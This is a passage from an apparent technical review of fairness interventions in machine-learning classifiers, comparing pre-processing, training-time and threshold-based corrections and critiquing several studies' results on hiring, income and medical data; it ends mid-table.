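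An extra stage can also do harm. The company could use the original features to reproduce any rule that uses altered ones, so altering features never improves the best achievable rule and can make it worse. In the earlier example, half of each group passes the test, and shortlisting everyone who passes gives equal selection rates and 75 per cent accuracy. Suppose a pre-processing method re-encodes the records to hide sex and loses the test result in the process. The company can still equalise selection rates, but only by choosing at random within each group, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

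### Comparing methods at the same limit

These proofs assume that the company knows η. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether ordinary models approximate η well enough for thresholds alone to suffice. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing competing methods some slack, and those methods often started from better models.

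To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap. Permitting a gap matters because exact equality can force the company to randomise decisions for every group but one. In one of their examples, a gap of five percentage points removed the need to randomise.

They dealt with the second problem by "unprocessing". Suppose an ordinary model is 83 per cent accurate with a gap of 25 points, and a model trained under a fairness constraint is 80 per cent accurate with a gap of 3, so neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing takes the constrained model's scores and picks the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 82 per cent, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model, with thresholds set for a 3-point gap, should then match or beat the constrained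 model's 80 per cent.

Cruz and Hardt paired four standard types of model with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods wherever they were compatible. This gave 20 combinations, including the standard models on their own. They trained each combination with 50 random settings on each of 11 evaluations, for 11,000 models in all. Five evaluations used US census survey data with four racial groups, five used the same data with only the two largest groups, and one used a medical survey. They defined fairness as equalized odds and measured it by the largest gap between any two groups in either error rate.

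In every evaluation, the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores, with only its thresholds adjusted, beat the other models or matched them within the margin of error at every permitted gap between groups. Learned fair representations, one of the two pre-processing methods, achieved small gaps but greatly reduced accuracy.

This is the best evidence that one stage can be enough, but it is less decisive than it looks. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that already included a fairness method. Two used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the protected attribute, and the third used an in-processing method. Adding thresholds to such a model creates a combined pipeline. Cruz and Hardt reply that these methods won because their scores were more accurate, not because they were fairer, and note that fairness methods can use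 far more computing power. Chance may also have played a part. All the winners used gradient boosting, and 250 of the 300 gradient-boosting models in each evaluation included a fairness method, so one of those 250 would often have come first even if the methods made no difference to the scores.

Cruz and Hardt also compared pairs of models on the census income task after adjusting the thresholds of both. The model with the more accurate unprocessed scores remained more accurate at every permitted gap, whether or not the other model had been trained for fairness. Fairness training therefore gave no advantage once the thresholds were adjusted.

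Some of the 11 evaluations were weak tests. On two of the tasks with two groups, the most accurate model had a gap below one percentage point before any correction, so there was almost nothing to fix. The medical survey had about 49,000 records and wide margins of error. All the data was in tables, where gradient boosting is known to work well. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future research.

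### Two studies from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, tested a combination directly. They extended the theory to predictions with more than two possible answers and developed an in-processing and a post-processing method, each designed to approach the best rule. To combine the two, they trained a model for fairness until its gap fell below a set level, then corrected its outputs. They used data on Brazilian college entrance exams and US incomes, with race as the protected attribute and five possible answers in each case.

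The combination gave slight improvements in some cases, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. That is roughly what the theory predicts when both methods have the same target. The finding is weaker evidence about pairs of methods that correct different problems, such as label repair followed by threshold setting. The in-between results also mean that the combination usually beat the weaker method, which could matter to a team that doesn't know which method will do better on its data.

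Which method did better depended on the dataset. With a very strict demographic parity limit, the output correction on the income data was 44.3 per cent accurate and left a gap of 5.5 percentage points, while the training method was 47.0 per cent accurate and left a gap of 2.6 points. On the CelebA photographs, the output correction was 2.3 percentage points more accurate, with almost the same gap. A team would have to test both to find the better stage, even though they are equivalent in theory.

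*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares single-stage interventions in a setting that should favour late correction, where models are trained on artificial records. A company may release such records when it cannot share its real ones. To protect individuals, the program that generates them counts how often combinations of features occur, adds random noise to the counts and samples new records from the result. The models therefore learn from a distorted version of the original population.

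Angelozzi and Arcolezi applied eight standard fairness methods at 12 levels of privacy, using four datasets, three types of model and 20 random seeds. They scored each result by how close it came to perfect accuracy (or a perfect F1-score) and a fairness gap of zero. The better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8 per cent of 11,088 comparisons, and the best in-processing method in 79.2 per cent. The average margins were small, at 0.02 and 0.03. Their explanation is that post-processing works on the model's predictions, whereas the other methods have to learn their corrections from noisy records.

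Post-processing also had better data, because the researchers tuned it on real held-out records, but the conclusions held when they repeated the test using privacy-protected records for tuning. They tested no combinations, so the study supports post-processing as a first choice but does not show that a second stage would add nothing. Their results with a different generator also show the limits of a late correction. That generator's artificial data lost so much useful information that, even with weak privacy protection, models stayed well below the accuracy they reached on real data, and fairness methods reduced the gaps but could not restore the accuracy.

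### When the conditions fail

The case for one stage depends on accurate probabilities, trustworthy labels, enough data for each group, access to the protected attribute at decision time, and one chosen measure of fairness, and a company may lack any of these.

**Accurate probabilities.** Thresholds change how many people the company shortlists from a group, but not how the model ranks them. Suppose 50 of the 100 women have a career break and a true probability of 0.5, but the model scores them at 0.35. The other 50 have a true probability of 0.3, but the model scores them at 0.45. The average score for women, 0.40, is correct. With a cut-off of 0.40, the company shortlists the 50 women without a break, of whom 15 are suitable. Of the 50 with a break, 25 are suitable. Shortlisting either 50 gives the same selection rate, so a demographic parity check would not reveal the mistake.

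To fix the order, the company has to change the data or the training. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated probabilities can increase both the remaining gap and the loss of accuracy after an output correction. Woodworth and colleagues' examples, in which the model had dropped a useful test, are an extreme case. Better features or more careful tuning might improve the scores as much as a fairness method applied before the correction, so a fair test of a combined pipeline would compare it with those alternatives.

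**Trustworthy labels.** In practice, η is the probability of a positive *recorded* label, so if the labels are biased, the best rule is only best at predicting recruiters' decisions. Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy against recorded labels, as most studies do. A method that corrected wrong labels could score lower on this test while finding more suitable people. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a company with biased labels should repair them before setting thresholds.

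A single stage needs enough data for each group. Cut-offs and training constraints are both unreliable when they are based on few people, and adding groups or possible answers leaves less data for each combination. Zhang, Li and colleagues divided CelebA in several ways and allowed an equalized odds gap of five percentage points. With two groups and four possible answers, their output correction and their training method both came within one point of that limit. With eight groups and sixteen answers, the output correction left a gap of 26 points and the training method left 35.

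Neither stage was enough on its own in that last test, so adding a second might help. Collecting more records from the smallest groups, or training in a way that borrows information from larger ones, could improve the scores the later correction uses. But every extra stage has settings to choose, and choosing them uses up data. A company with few records from one group may do better to use them all to tune a single correction.

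**The protected attribute at decision time.** All three of the routes to the cut-offs in the table need to know whether an applicant is a man or a woman, because the final rule treats the two differently. Moving the intervention to an earlier stage does not remove this requirement. If the company may use sex in training but not in decisions, Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule replaces it with a guess. For equal numbers of men and women, the cut-off becomes

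1/2 + t × (2q − 1),

where q is the probability that someone with these features is a man, and η is now the chance of a positive label given the features alone. In the earlier example, 90 men and 10 women had no career break. If that were the only clue, q would be 0.9 for all of them, and with t at 0.1 those ten women would face a cut-off of 0.58. Women with a career break would face 0.42. The rule closes the gap partly by holding some women to a stricter standard, and it can be no more accurate than one that uses sex directly.

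It also needs a second accurate model to estimate q. Training the main model to rely less on such proxies could leave a smaller gap for the output correction to close, so less would depend on guessing each person's sex.

A single stage can meet one chosen fairness measure while missing another. In the table, cut-offs of 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women equalise selection rates, but they select 75 per cent of suitable women and 67 per cent of suitable men. Equal opportunity, which requires those two percentages to match, would need cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43, leaving a gap of eight percentage points in selection rates. Jiang and Dobriban approximately met three goals with one output correction, so several goals do not necessarily require several stages.

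Changing thresholds cannot achieve some goals, however. In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests on private data, the fairness methods reduced the average gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates by 9 and 12 percentage points, but the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points. If each group already has its most accurate threshold, moving the thresholds can equalise accuracy only by adding mistakes about the group the model predicts better. To make fewer mistakes about the other group, the company needs better data on it or a different model.

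## How does a combined pipeline work?

In a combined pipeline, a company first corrects its records and trains a model on them with an unmodified learning algorithm. It then measures the gap that remains between groups in the model's decisions and closes it with a separate cut-off for each group. This uses each stage for what it does better, since correcting the data can improve how the model ranks people and the cut-offs control how many it selects from each group.

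Pre-processing can improve which women are shortlisted while the threshold still controls how many. In the earlier example about career breaks, the model ranked the women in the wrong order, so only 15 of the 50 it shortlisted were suitable. Suppose the error came from recruiters who underrated women with breaks, and correcting the labels fixes the ranking. The same cut-off now shortlists the other 50 women, of whom 25 are suitable.

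Studies of pre-processing and of post-processing have both recommended combining methods. Oldfield and colleagues found that feature repair, a pre-processing method, did little by itself for group fairness in the data, and suggest using it with other techniques. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) tested output correction alone. Some disparity remained on new data in every real-world dataset, and on one about drug use the adjusted disparity doubled. The paper recommends combining stages for datasets that don't suit output correction. In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) call such combinations "multistage processors" and investigate whether the stages do more together than separately. They knew of no earlier results, although Zhang, Wu and Wu published a two-phase algorithm of this kind in 2017.

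A combined pipeline leaves the learning algorithm unchanged but still trains a new model, so the company must be able to retrain. If a vendor retrains on its own schedule or supplies only predictions, which Narla notes is common, the company can use only post-processing. Post-processing also carries a legal risk, even if the data is corrected first. The documentation for Fairlearn, the open-source library that provides ThresholdOptimizer, warns that separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

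### Joining the stages

The company needs three separate sets of records: one to train the model, one to choose the thresholds and one to test the result. Narla's random forest showed what can go wrong when the thresholds come from the training records. The guarantees in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) formally assume this separation. Users can easily miss it because Fairlearn's tool trains the model and chooses the thresholds on the same records unless the user supplies a finished model.

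Setting aside data for one step leaves fewer people for the others. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) split 376,357 records from an Irish healthcare organisation into 50 per cent for training, 40 per cent for fitting the output correction and 10 per cent for the final test. Their smallest group had 9,217 records, so only about 900 were left for the test. Small samples matter most when the company wants a very small gap. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) explains that a stricter limit requires the correction to fit the sample more closely, so the correction's results vary more on new data.

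The company should split the records before correcting any of them, and correct only the training set. Reweighted records can hide a gap between groups that reappears among actual applicants, so a company that chose its thresholds on those records might not see the gap it needs to correct. Oversampling adds copies or near-copies of records from small groups. If the company splits the data after oversampling, copies of one person's record can end up in both the training and test sets and make the model look better than it is.

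Reweighing works only if the learner uses the weights, a requirement that Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) include in a standard fact sheet on the method in *BiMi Sheets*. Some software doesn't support this. For example, the neural network classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has accepted sample weights only since version 1.7. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues avoid this requirement by drawing a new training set at random, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight. This approach works with any learner.

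Weights may have little effect even on a learner that accepts them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep neural networks early in training, but that if the network could classify all its training examples correctly, the effect faded as training continued. Weights make some mistakes count more than others, which matters less once the network makes no mistakes on the training data. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. A company that reweights its data for a large network should therefore check whether the predictions change.

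### Why the thresholds come last

The first stage changes what a score means. In the previous section's example, men's true probabilities of a positive label ran evenly from 0.2 to 1, and women's from 0 to 0.8. Reweighing counts each man with a positive label 0.83 times and each man with a negative label 1.25 times. A model that knows applicants' sex and fits the weighted data perfectly gives a man whose true probability is η a score of

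0.83η / (0.83η + 1.25(1 − η)).

The score for men is 0.5 when η is 0.6. The weights are reversed for women, so their score is 0.5 when η is 0.4. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the company shortlists half of each group, so in this example reweighing closes the whole gap in shortlisting rates.

Now suppose the company applies its old model's thresholds, 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, to the new scores. Those thresholds also gave equal selection rates when used alone. With both corrections, the company shortlists 38 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women, because it has corrected the same gap twice. If it had fitted the thresholds to the new model's scores, it would have left both at 0.5. The company has to refit the thresholds whenever it changes the data or retrains the model.

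Some pipelines recalibrate the scores between the two stages. Scores are calibrated within groups if, for example, 70 per cent of the men who score 0.7 have a positive label, and likewise for women. Reweighing breaks this calibration. For example, a score of 0.5 might then mean a 60 per cent chance of a positive label for a man but a 40 per cent chance for a woman. The usual fix is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression that converts each group's scores back into probabilities.

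In this example, however, recalibrating to the original labels undoes the reweighing by turning every score back into η. At a cut-off of 0.5, the company would again shortlist 62.5 per cent of the men and 37.5 per cent of the women, and only new thresholds could close the gap. Recalibration would not undo an improvement in how the model ranks people within a group, because Platt scaling normally preserves their order.

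A company that searches for the best cut-offs on held-out data doesn't need to recalibrate, because it would select the same people either way. Methods that treat scores as probabilities do need recalibration. One such method, described in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), makes positive and negative predictions equally reliable in every group. It needs only calibrated scores and group membership, but it has a solution only if at least one pair of reliability rates is achievable in every group.

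Calibration is also a poor substitute for group thresholds. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared the two on artificial patient data covering 16 diseases. Group thresholds reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 held-out runs, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. Platt scaling by group gave better-calibrated probabilities but reduced the gap in only 19 of the 48 runs. McConvey and colleagues calibrated their college model separately for domestic and international students before testing any corrections, and concluded that calibration alone could not eliminate the gaps.

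For any goal except demographic parity, the company needs trustworthy labels for its held-out records as well as its training records. If it corrected its training labels because it distrusted the recruiters, recalibrating against the recruiters' original verdicts brings their bias back into the scores. Choosing thresholds that equalise true positive rates on those verdicts also brings the bias back.

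### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The double correction is one example of a more general problem. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. In one of their examples, a selection process accepts 75 per cent of each of two groups of equally qualified people, on average. Everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance. In group A, half the people are certain to get in and half have a 50 per cent chance. If everyone applies twice, the chance of at least one acceptance is

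group B: 1 − 0.25² = 93.75 per cent

group A: the average of 100 and 75 per cent, or 87.5 per cent.

Comparing acceptance rates in one round would not have revealed this. Dwork and Ilvento also note that individuals' chances have moved closer together, from a range of 50 to 100 per cent to a range of 75 to 100. A group measure can therefore show a new problem while differences between people are shrinking.

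In another example, two advertisers compete for one space on a web page. The first offers jobs and bids equally for qualified men and women. The second sells household goods and bids more for women, so it wins the space more often when the viewer is a woman. Qualified women then see fewer job advertisements than qualified men, although the job advertiser treated both sexes alike. The job advertiser could bid more for women in general. But if the household goods advertiser bids most for new mothers, the additional job advertisements would go mainly to women without young children. Men and women could then see job advertisements at the same rate while new mothers remained excluded.

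In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) examined hiring in two steps, interviews and then job offers. In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply, and the company interviews 20 and hires two. If it interviews the minority at three times the majority's rate, it sees 15 majority and five minority applicants. Hiring from them at equal rates gives an expected 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority hires. Interviewing at equal rates and then hiring minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate gives the same result. If one step favours the minority threefold and the other favours the majority threefold, the two cancel out.

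The effects of the two steps multiply in this way only if the company judges people by their suitability for the job at both steps. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are suitable, but only 80 of the men and 50 of the women have a good CV. The company interviews everyone with a good CV, then hires every suitable person it interviews. Each step treats men and women who meet its own standard alike, but the company hires 80 of the suitable men and only 50 of the suitable women. The second step cannot correct this because the other 50 women never reach it.

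These results concern chains of decisions about people, whereas pre-processing and thresholds both act on a single decision, so they don't prove that a combined pipeline will fail. A company that sets its thresholds last measures the combined effect of every step up to the shortlist and can correct the gap it finds there. The results matter more for decisions made after the shortlist. If interviewers prefer men, equal shortlisting rates will not produce equal hiring rates. Ferrara argues that because fair parts don't guarantee a fair whole, an analysis of bias must also cover the people and procedures around a model.

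Unfair parts can also make a fair system, so Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing parts separately cannot show whether the whole is fair. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses their work to argue for correcting only one component. It studies systems in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents, and changes only the part that ranks those documents. It leaves the initial search alone because no later stage can recover a document that the search has missed.

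### A three-stage recruitment pipeline

In June 2026, Assafuah, Turner and colleagues published *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems*. Their pipeline applies a fairness penalty during training, in addition to the data and threshold stages. They tested it on 45,175 records from the Adult dataset, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being selected by an employer. In these records, 31.3 per cent of men and 11.4 per cent of women have the positive label. A model that predicted every label correctly would therefore have a disparate impact ratio of 0.36, so any model that reaches 0.80 must predict some labels incorrectly.

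The study used 60 per cent of the records for training, 20 per cent for setting thresholds and 20 per cent for testing, and compared a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. Gender, race and age were left out of the models' inputs. The first stage reweights the training data and adds artificial records made by blending similar real ones, a technique called SMOTE. The second runs up to three rounds of training with a penalty on group disparities. The details vary by model. The neural network's penalty, for example, targets the correlation between its predictions and the protected attributes.

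The third stage tries 99 possible cut-offs for each group and looks for the combination that minimises

EOD + 0.5 × DPD + 5 × max(0, 0.80 − DI).

EOD stands for the equal opportunity difference, DPD for the demographic parity difference and DI for the disparate impact ratio. Both differences are absolute values. (Roy and colleagues use EOD for the equalized odds difference, a stricter measure.) The last term is zero when the ratio is at least 0.80. Each hundredth the ratio falls below 0.80 adds 0.05 to the total, the same as a five-percentage-point increase in EOD.

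This formula treats the 80% rule as a penalty, although Assafuah and colleagues call it a "hard constraint". Suppose one pair of cut-offs gives a ratio of 0.78, an EOD of 0.02 and a DPD of 0.05, for a total of 0.02 + 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.145. Another pair passes the rule with a ratio of 0.81 and has the same DPD, but its EOD is 0.13, so its total is 0.155. The optimiser would choose the first pair, even though it fails the rule. The formula also has no term for accuracy. To stop the optimiser from equalising the groups by rejecting nearly everyone, Assafuah and colleagues require it to select between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent of applicants.

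The disparate impact ratio did not improve steadily from stage to stage.

| Disparate impact ratio | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.190 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| After data correction | 0.413 | 0.321 | 0.412 |
| After fairness penalty | 0.256 | 0.267 | 0.324 |
| After group thresholds | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.861 |

Adding the training penalty worsened the ratio in all three models. Assafuah and colleagues discuss only the logistic regression's fall, from 0.413 to 0.256. They describe it as a deliberate choice to leave more of the correction to the final stage, but do not test this explanation. The penalty also widened the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates for the random forest and the neural network. Only the logistic regression benefited at all, with its equal opportunity difference falling from 0.378 to 0.285. The thresholds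 then raised every ratio above 0.80.

The next table compares the uncorrected models with the full pipeline. The selection rates are calculated from the published ratios and differences. The uncorrected figures come from a single random split of the data, while the corrected figures are averages over five splits.

| Before and after | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
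| DPD | 0.286 to 0.054 | 0.283 to 0.034 | 0.273 to 0.041 |
| EOD | 0.378 to 0.044 | 0.355 to 0.071 | 0.362 to 0.084 |
| Men selected | 35% to 28% | 35% to 17% | 34% to 29% |
| Women selected | 7% to 23% | 7% to 14% | 7% to 25% |
| Accuracy | 0.807 to 0.779 | 0.810 to 0.804 | 0.816 to 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.636 to 0.564 | 0.643 to 0.438 | 0.638 to 0.636 |

The demographic parity difference fell by 81 per cent for the logistic regression, 88 per cent for the random forest and 85 per cent for the neural network. The equal opportunity difference fell by 88, 80 and 77 per cent for the same models. Assafuah and colleagues report smaller reductions, of 70 to 85 per cent and 47 to 75 per cent respectively. Most of their figures match the change from the end of the first stage rather than from the uncorrected model, so they understate the pipeline's total effect on the paper's own measures.

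Accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Assafuah and colleagues recommend the random forest because its accuracy fell the least, but its recall, the share of people with positive labels that it selected, fell by 20.5 points. Out of 1,000 applicants, 248 of whom have positive labels, the model originally selected about 261, including 159 with positive labels. After correction, it selected about 162, including 109 with positive labels. It missed 50 more people with positive labels but also made nearly 50 fewer wrong selections, so accuracy hardly changed.

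The random forest narrowed the gap mainly by selecting fewer men. Among those 1,000 applicants, men lost about 121 places and women gained about 22. Some women benefited, so this is not strictly levelling down, but a company that needs to fill 261 places would find the result hard to use. The neural network reached a higher ratio mostly by selecting more women, and its recall was almost unchanged.

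Assafuah and colleagues also stress that ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people with positive labels above the rest, stayed the same. The final stage could not have affected it, because thresholds don't change the scores.

### What did the earlier stages add?

Assafuah and colleagues conclude that coordinated intervention at several stages works better than any single technique. They base this on comparing their combined pipeline with two single-stage methods, reweighing from IBM's AI Fairness 360 library and Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. Each cell below gives results for the logistic regression, random forest and neural network, in that order.

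| Method | DI | EOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing alone | 0.731, 0.445, 0.651 | 0.021, 0.178, 0.006 | 0.797, 0.806, 0.805 |
| Thresholds alone | 0.962, 0.984, 0.946 | 0.152, 0.084, 0.189 | 0.794, 0.798, 0.800 |
| All three stages | 0.810, 0.804, 0.861 | 0.044, 0.071, 0.084 | 0.779, 0.804, 0.774 |

Thresholds alone passed the 80% rule in every model, with higher ratios than the full pipeline. They were also more accurate for the logistic regression and the neural network, by 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points. The full pipeline had a smaller equal opportunity difference in all three models, but only by 1.3 points for the random forest. Each test set contained about 335 women with positive labels, so the sampling error in one measurement is around three points. Averaging five splits reduces this error only somewhat, because the splits share many of the same people.

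The larger differences may reflect the methods' different objectives. Assafuah and colleagues set Fairlearn's tool to equalise selection rates and maximise accuracy, while their own optimiser gives the equal opportunity difference twice the weight of the selection gap. Fairlearn's documentation also lists equal true positive rates and equalized odds as options, although Assafuah and colleagues say that threshold methods such as Fairlearn's optimise for demographic parity alone. Version 0.13 added a setting that permits a chosen gap for most constraints. However, the tool accepts only one type of constraint at a time, so it could not have minimised the same combined formula.

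A fair test would apply the same final optimiser to an uncorrected model. Assafuah and colleagues report no such ablation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the first two stages from the effect of a different formula. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The uncorrected models' true positive rates favoured men. Equal selection rates probably made them favour women, because the number of women selected then far exceeds the number with positive labels. Some thresholds between those two settings should therefore give the uncorrected model a smaller equal opportunity difference than either setting does.

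If that difference changes linearly between the two settings, an uncorrected logistic regression with the same selection gap as the full pipeline would have an EOD of about 0.06, compared with the pipeline's 0.044. The estimate is about 0.04 for the random forest, compared with the pipeline's 0.071, and about 0.12 for the neural network, compared with 0.084. The true relationship is probably curved, so these estimates cannot replace the missing test, but they suggest that better-chosen thresholds could account for much of the pipeline's advantage over Fairlearn, and perhaps all of it for the random forest.

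Reweighing alone gave all three models higher ratios than the pipeline's first stage, which combined reweighing with artificial records. For the logistic regression, the ratios were 0.731 and 0.413. The added records may have weakened the correction, though the two versions could also differ in other ways. With reweighing alone, the logistic regression also had a smaller equal opportunity difference and higher accuracy than with the full pipeline. Its ratio was already close to 0.80, so a slight adjustment of its thresholds might have been enough to pass the 80% rule. Assafuah and colleagues did not test reweighing and threshold adjustment together without the artificial records.

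## Do combinations outperform single interventions?

The recruitment study compared one three-stage pipeline with two single methods, so it could not show how other combinations would have done. Other researchers have tested many methods on the same data, alone and together. Some found that combining methods narrowed the average gap between groups, while others found that the gap widened. An average over many combinations can hide whether a particular one did better than each of its methods alone, but readers can often check this in the published tables, including for pre-processing followed by post-processing.

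### Fifty combinations on four datasets

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) was the first large test of combined interventions. It combined nine methods, two that change the data, four that change training and three that change the outputs, in every way that uses at most one per stage. It compared the resulting 26 pairs and 24 sets of three with the nine single methods and an uncorrected logistic regression on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and 30,488 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. Every method kept its default settings, and each run was repeated on three random splits of the data.

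For each dataset, Ghai and colleagues averaged nine fairness measures over all the runs with the same number of interventions. Across the four datasets, two interventions beat one in 20 of the 36 comparisons, while three beat two in 18 and did worse in the other 18. There were only eight comparisons for accuracy and the F1 score, and three interventions did worse than two in six of them. Ghai and colleagues suggest that teams should usually stop at two. That seems sensible, but 20 to 16 is a narrow lead, especially as many of the measures are correlated.

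A count of wins also leaves out their size. The gap in selection rates fell from 12 percentage points with no intervention to 5 with two. The share of group measures with a gap below one point rose from 2 per cent with no intervention to 12 per cent with three, so most gaps were still at least one point. With three interventions, the models selected 44 per cent of people in the disadvantaged groups, up from 34 per cent, but they also selected more people in the advantaged groups. The overall selection rate rose by seven points, which would not help an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

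The models also became less reliable, especially for the groups the interventions were meant to help. With three interventions instead of none, the F1 score fell from 69 to 61 per cent for advantaged groups and from 63 to 49 per cent for disadvantaged ones. The gap in F1 scores doubled from 6 to 12 points while the gap in selection rates narrowed. Ghai and colleagues examined 13 interventions that narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women on the Adult dataset. Ten lowered the true positive rate for men, women or both, and only three raised it for both.

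Each of these averages covers a different mix of methods. Optimized pre-processing alters the training records to weaken their link with the protected attribute while limiting how much each record changes. It is one of the nine single methods, but it appears in 7 of the 26 pairs and in half of the sets of three. Its strengths and weaknesses therefore affect the average more as the number of interventions rises, as do those of feature repair, the other pre-processing method.

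Ghai and colleagues also argue that combining interventions makes it easier to achieve both high performance and fairness. Without any intervention, higher F1 scores tended to come with larger gaps in selection rates (rank correlation 0.68). With three interventions, the correlation was −0.06. But the 0.68 correlation is based on only 12 results, from three splits of each of four datasets, so it mainly reflects differences between datasets. A correlation can also disappear because F1 scores fall without a matching gain in fairness.

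### Pre- and post-processing in the rankings

Ghai and colleagues ranked all 60 options on most of their measures and published the top ten and bottom ten for each. Six of the options pair a pre-processing method with a post-processing method. In the table below, "middle" means a rank from 11 to 50. "Calibrated odds" is a post-processing method designed to equalise error rates while keeping scores calibrated.

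| Option | Selection gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56 | middle | 51 | 1 |
| Optimized pre-processing + equalized odds | 8 | 4 | middle | middle |
| Optimized pre-processing + calibrated odds | 53 | middle | 58 | middle |
| Optimized pre-processing + reject option | middle | middle | middle | 55 |
| Feature repair + equalized odds | middle | middle | 9 | middle |
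| Feature repair + calibrated odds | 59 | 59 | 59 | middle |
| Feature repair + reject option | middle | middle | middle | 59 |

Optimized pre-processing followed by the equalized odds correction did best. It ranked in the top ten for gaps in both selection rates and true positive rates, while neither method alone ranked in the top ten for either gap. This is some evidence that the two stages helped each other. But ranks do not show the size of an improvement, and the researchers had trouble running optimized pre-processing on the bank data, so its averages may cover three datasets instead of four.

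Feature repair followed by calibrated odds ranked 59th on all three gaps, worse than no intervention. Calibrated odds alone ranked 60th on all three, so repairing the data first hardly helped.

The choice of post-processing method can matter even after two other interventions. Ghai and colleagues combined optimized pre-processing with a training method in which an auditor searches for badly treated subgroups. With reject-option classification as the last step, this combination appeared in the top ten more often than any other option, but with the equalized odds correction instead, it appeared in the bottom ten most often.

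This reversal depends on counting every measure equally. The version with the equalized odds correction had the smallest gaps of all 60 options in both selection rates and true positive rates, but it did badly on accuracy, the F1 score and three other fairness measures, two of which compare individuals instead of groups. A company that cared most about equal selection rates might have chosen this combination even though it looked worst overall.

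### Planted biases and real patients

A fairness method is more likely to work when researchers know what is wrong with the data. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested this in *FairSelect*, first with artificial patient records and then with real ones. Their toolkit offers twelve fairness methods and seven types of model, and it compares groups defined by combinations of race and gender. Most of the artificial datasets contained one deliberate bias that matched a particular method. For example, one had distorted labels near the decision boundary, which label massaging is meant to correct.

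Souligne and colleagues predicted which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. They developed their models on 8,777 patients from six US states and tested them on 2,383 patients from five other states. The table gives the average change from an uncorrected model. A negative change in a gap is an improvement.

| Average change | Artificial data, single methods | Artificial data, combinations | Stroke data, single methods | Stroke data, combinations |
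|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | −0.0175 | −0.0331 | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Demographic parity gap | −0.0153 | −0.0285 | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| Accuracy | −0.0036 | −0.0206 | −0.015 | −0.026 |
| ROC AUC | −0.0014 | −0.0125 | −0.011 | −0.048 |

On the artificial data, combinations narrowed both gaps almost twice as much as single methods, but they lost nearly six times as much accuracy. Their effects on equalized odds were also less predictable, spanning a range of 1.17 from the largest improvement to the largest deterioration, compared with 0.73 for single methods.

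On the stroke data, only 26.2 per cent of combinations and 22.3 per cent of single methods reduced the equalized odds gap, and on average combinations widened it more than twice as much as single methods did. A few very bad results can dominate these averages, because the uncorrected random forest had a gap of 0.063, which a method could narrow by at most 0.063 but widen by more than 0.9. The averages therefore show that combining carried a larger risk, while the shares that improved suggest that a combination was about as likely to help as a single method.

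The new population may explain some of the failures. Black patients made up 9 per cent of the development group and 28 per cent of the test group, and the stroke rate was 7 per cent in the development group and 15 per cent in the test group, so a correction that suited the first may not have suited the second. This is a severe test, but hospitals face the same problem when they use a model developed elsewhere.

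Souligne and colleagues describe the results more favourably, writing that combined methods "produced the strongest overall fairness improvements" and were more likely than single methods to improve both measures. The first claim is true of the best combinations but not of the average one. The second may be true of improving both measures at once, but single methods reduced the demographic parity gap slightly more often, in 27.4 per cent of runs against 26.2. The best combination also had the advantage of being chosen from a larger pool. Three methods for the data, five for training and four for the outputs make 12 single methods, but 107 combinations with at most one method per stage. The best of 107 will tend to look better than the best of 12 even if combining methods has no effect.

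It is also unclear how much the additional stages contributed to the best results. Reweighing followed by a balanced ensemble, which trains several models on samples with equal numbers from each group, cut the random forest's demographic parity gap from 0.032 to 0.012. The ensemble alone achieved the same reduction. Adding a reject-option step reduced the gap to 0.006 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.014 to 0.018.

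The largest improvements were in a decision tree whose equalized odds gap started at 1.000, the highest possible. Reweighing, the ensemble and a reject-option step together reduced the gap to 0.308 and made the model more accurate. But an ordinary random forest with no fairness method did better on every measure.

| Stroke model | Accuracy | ROC AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
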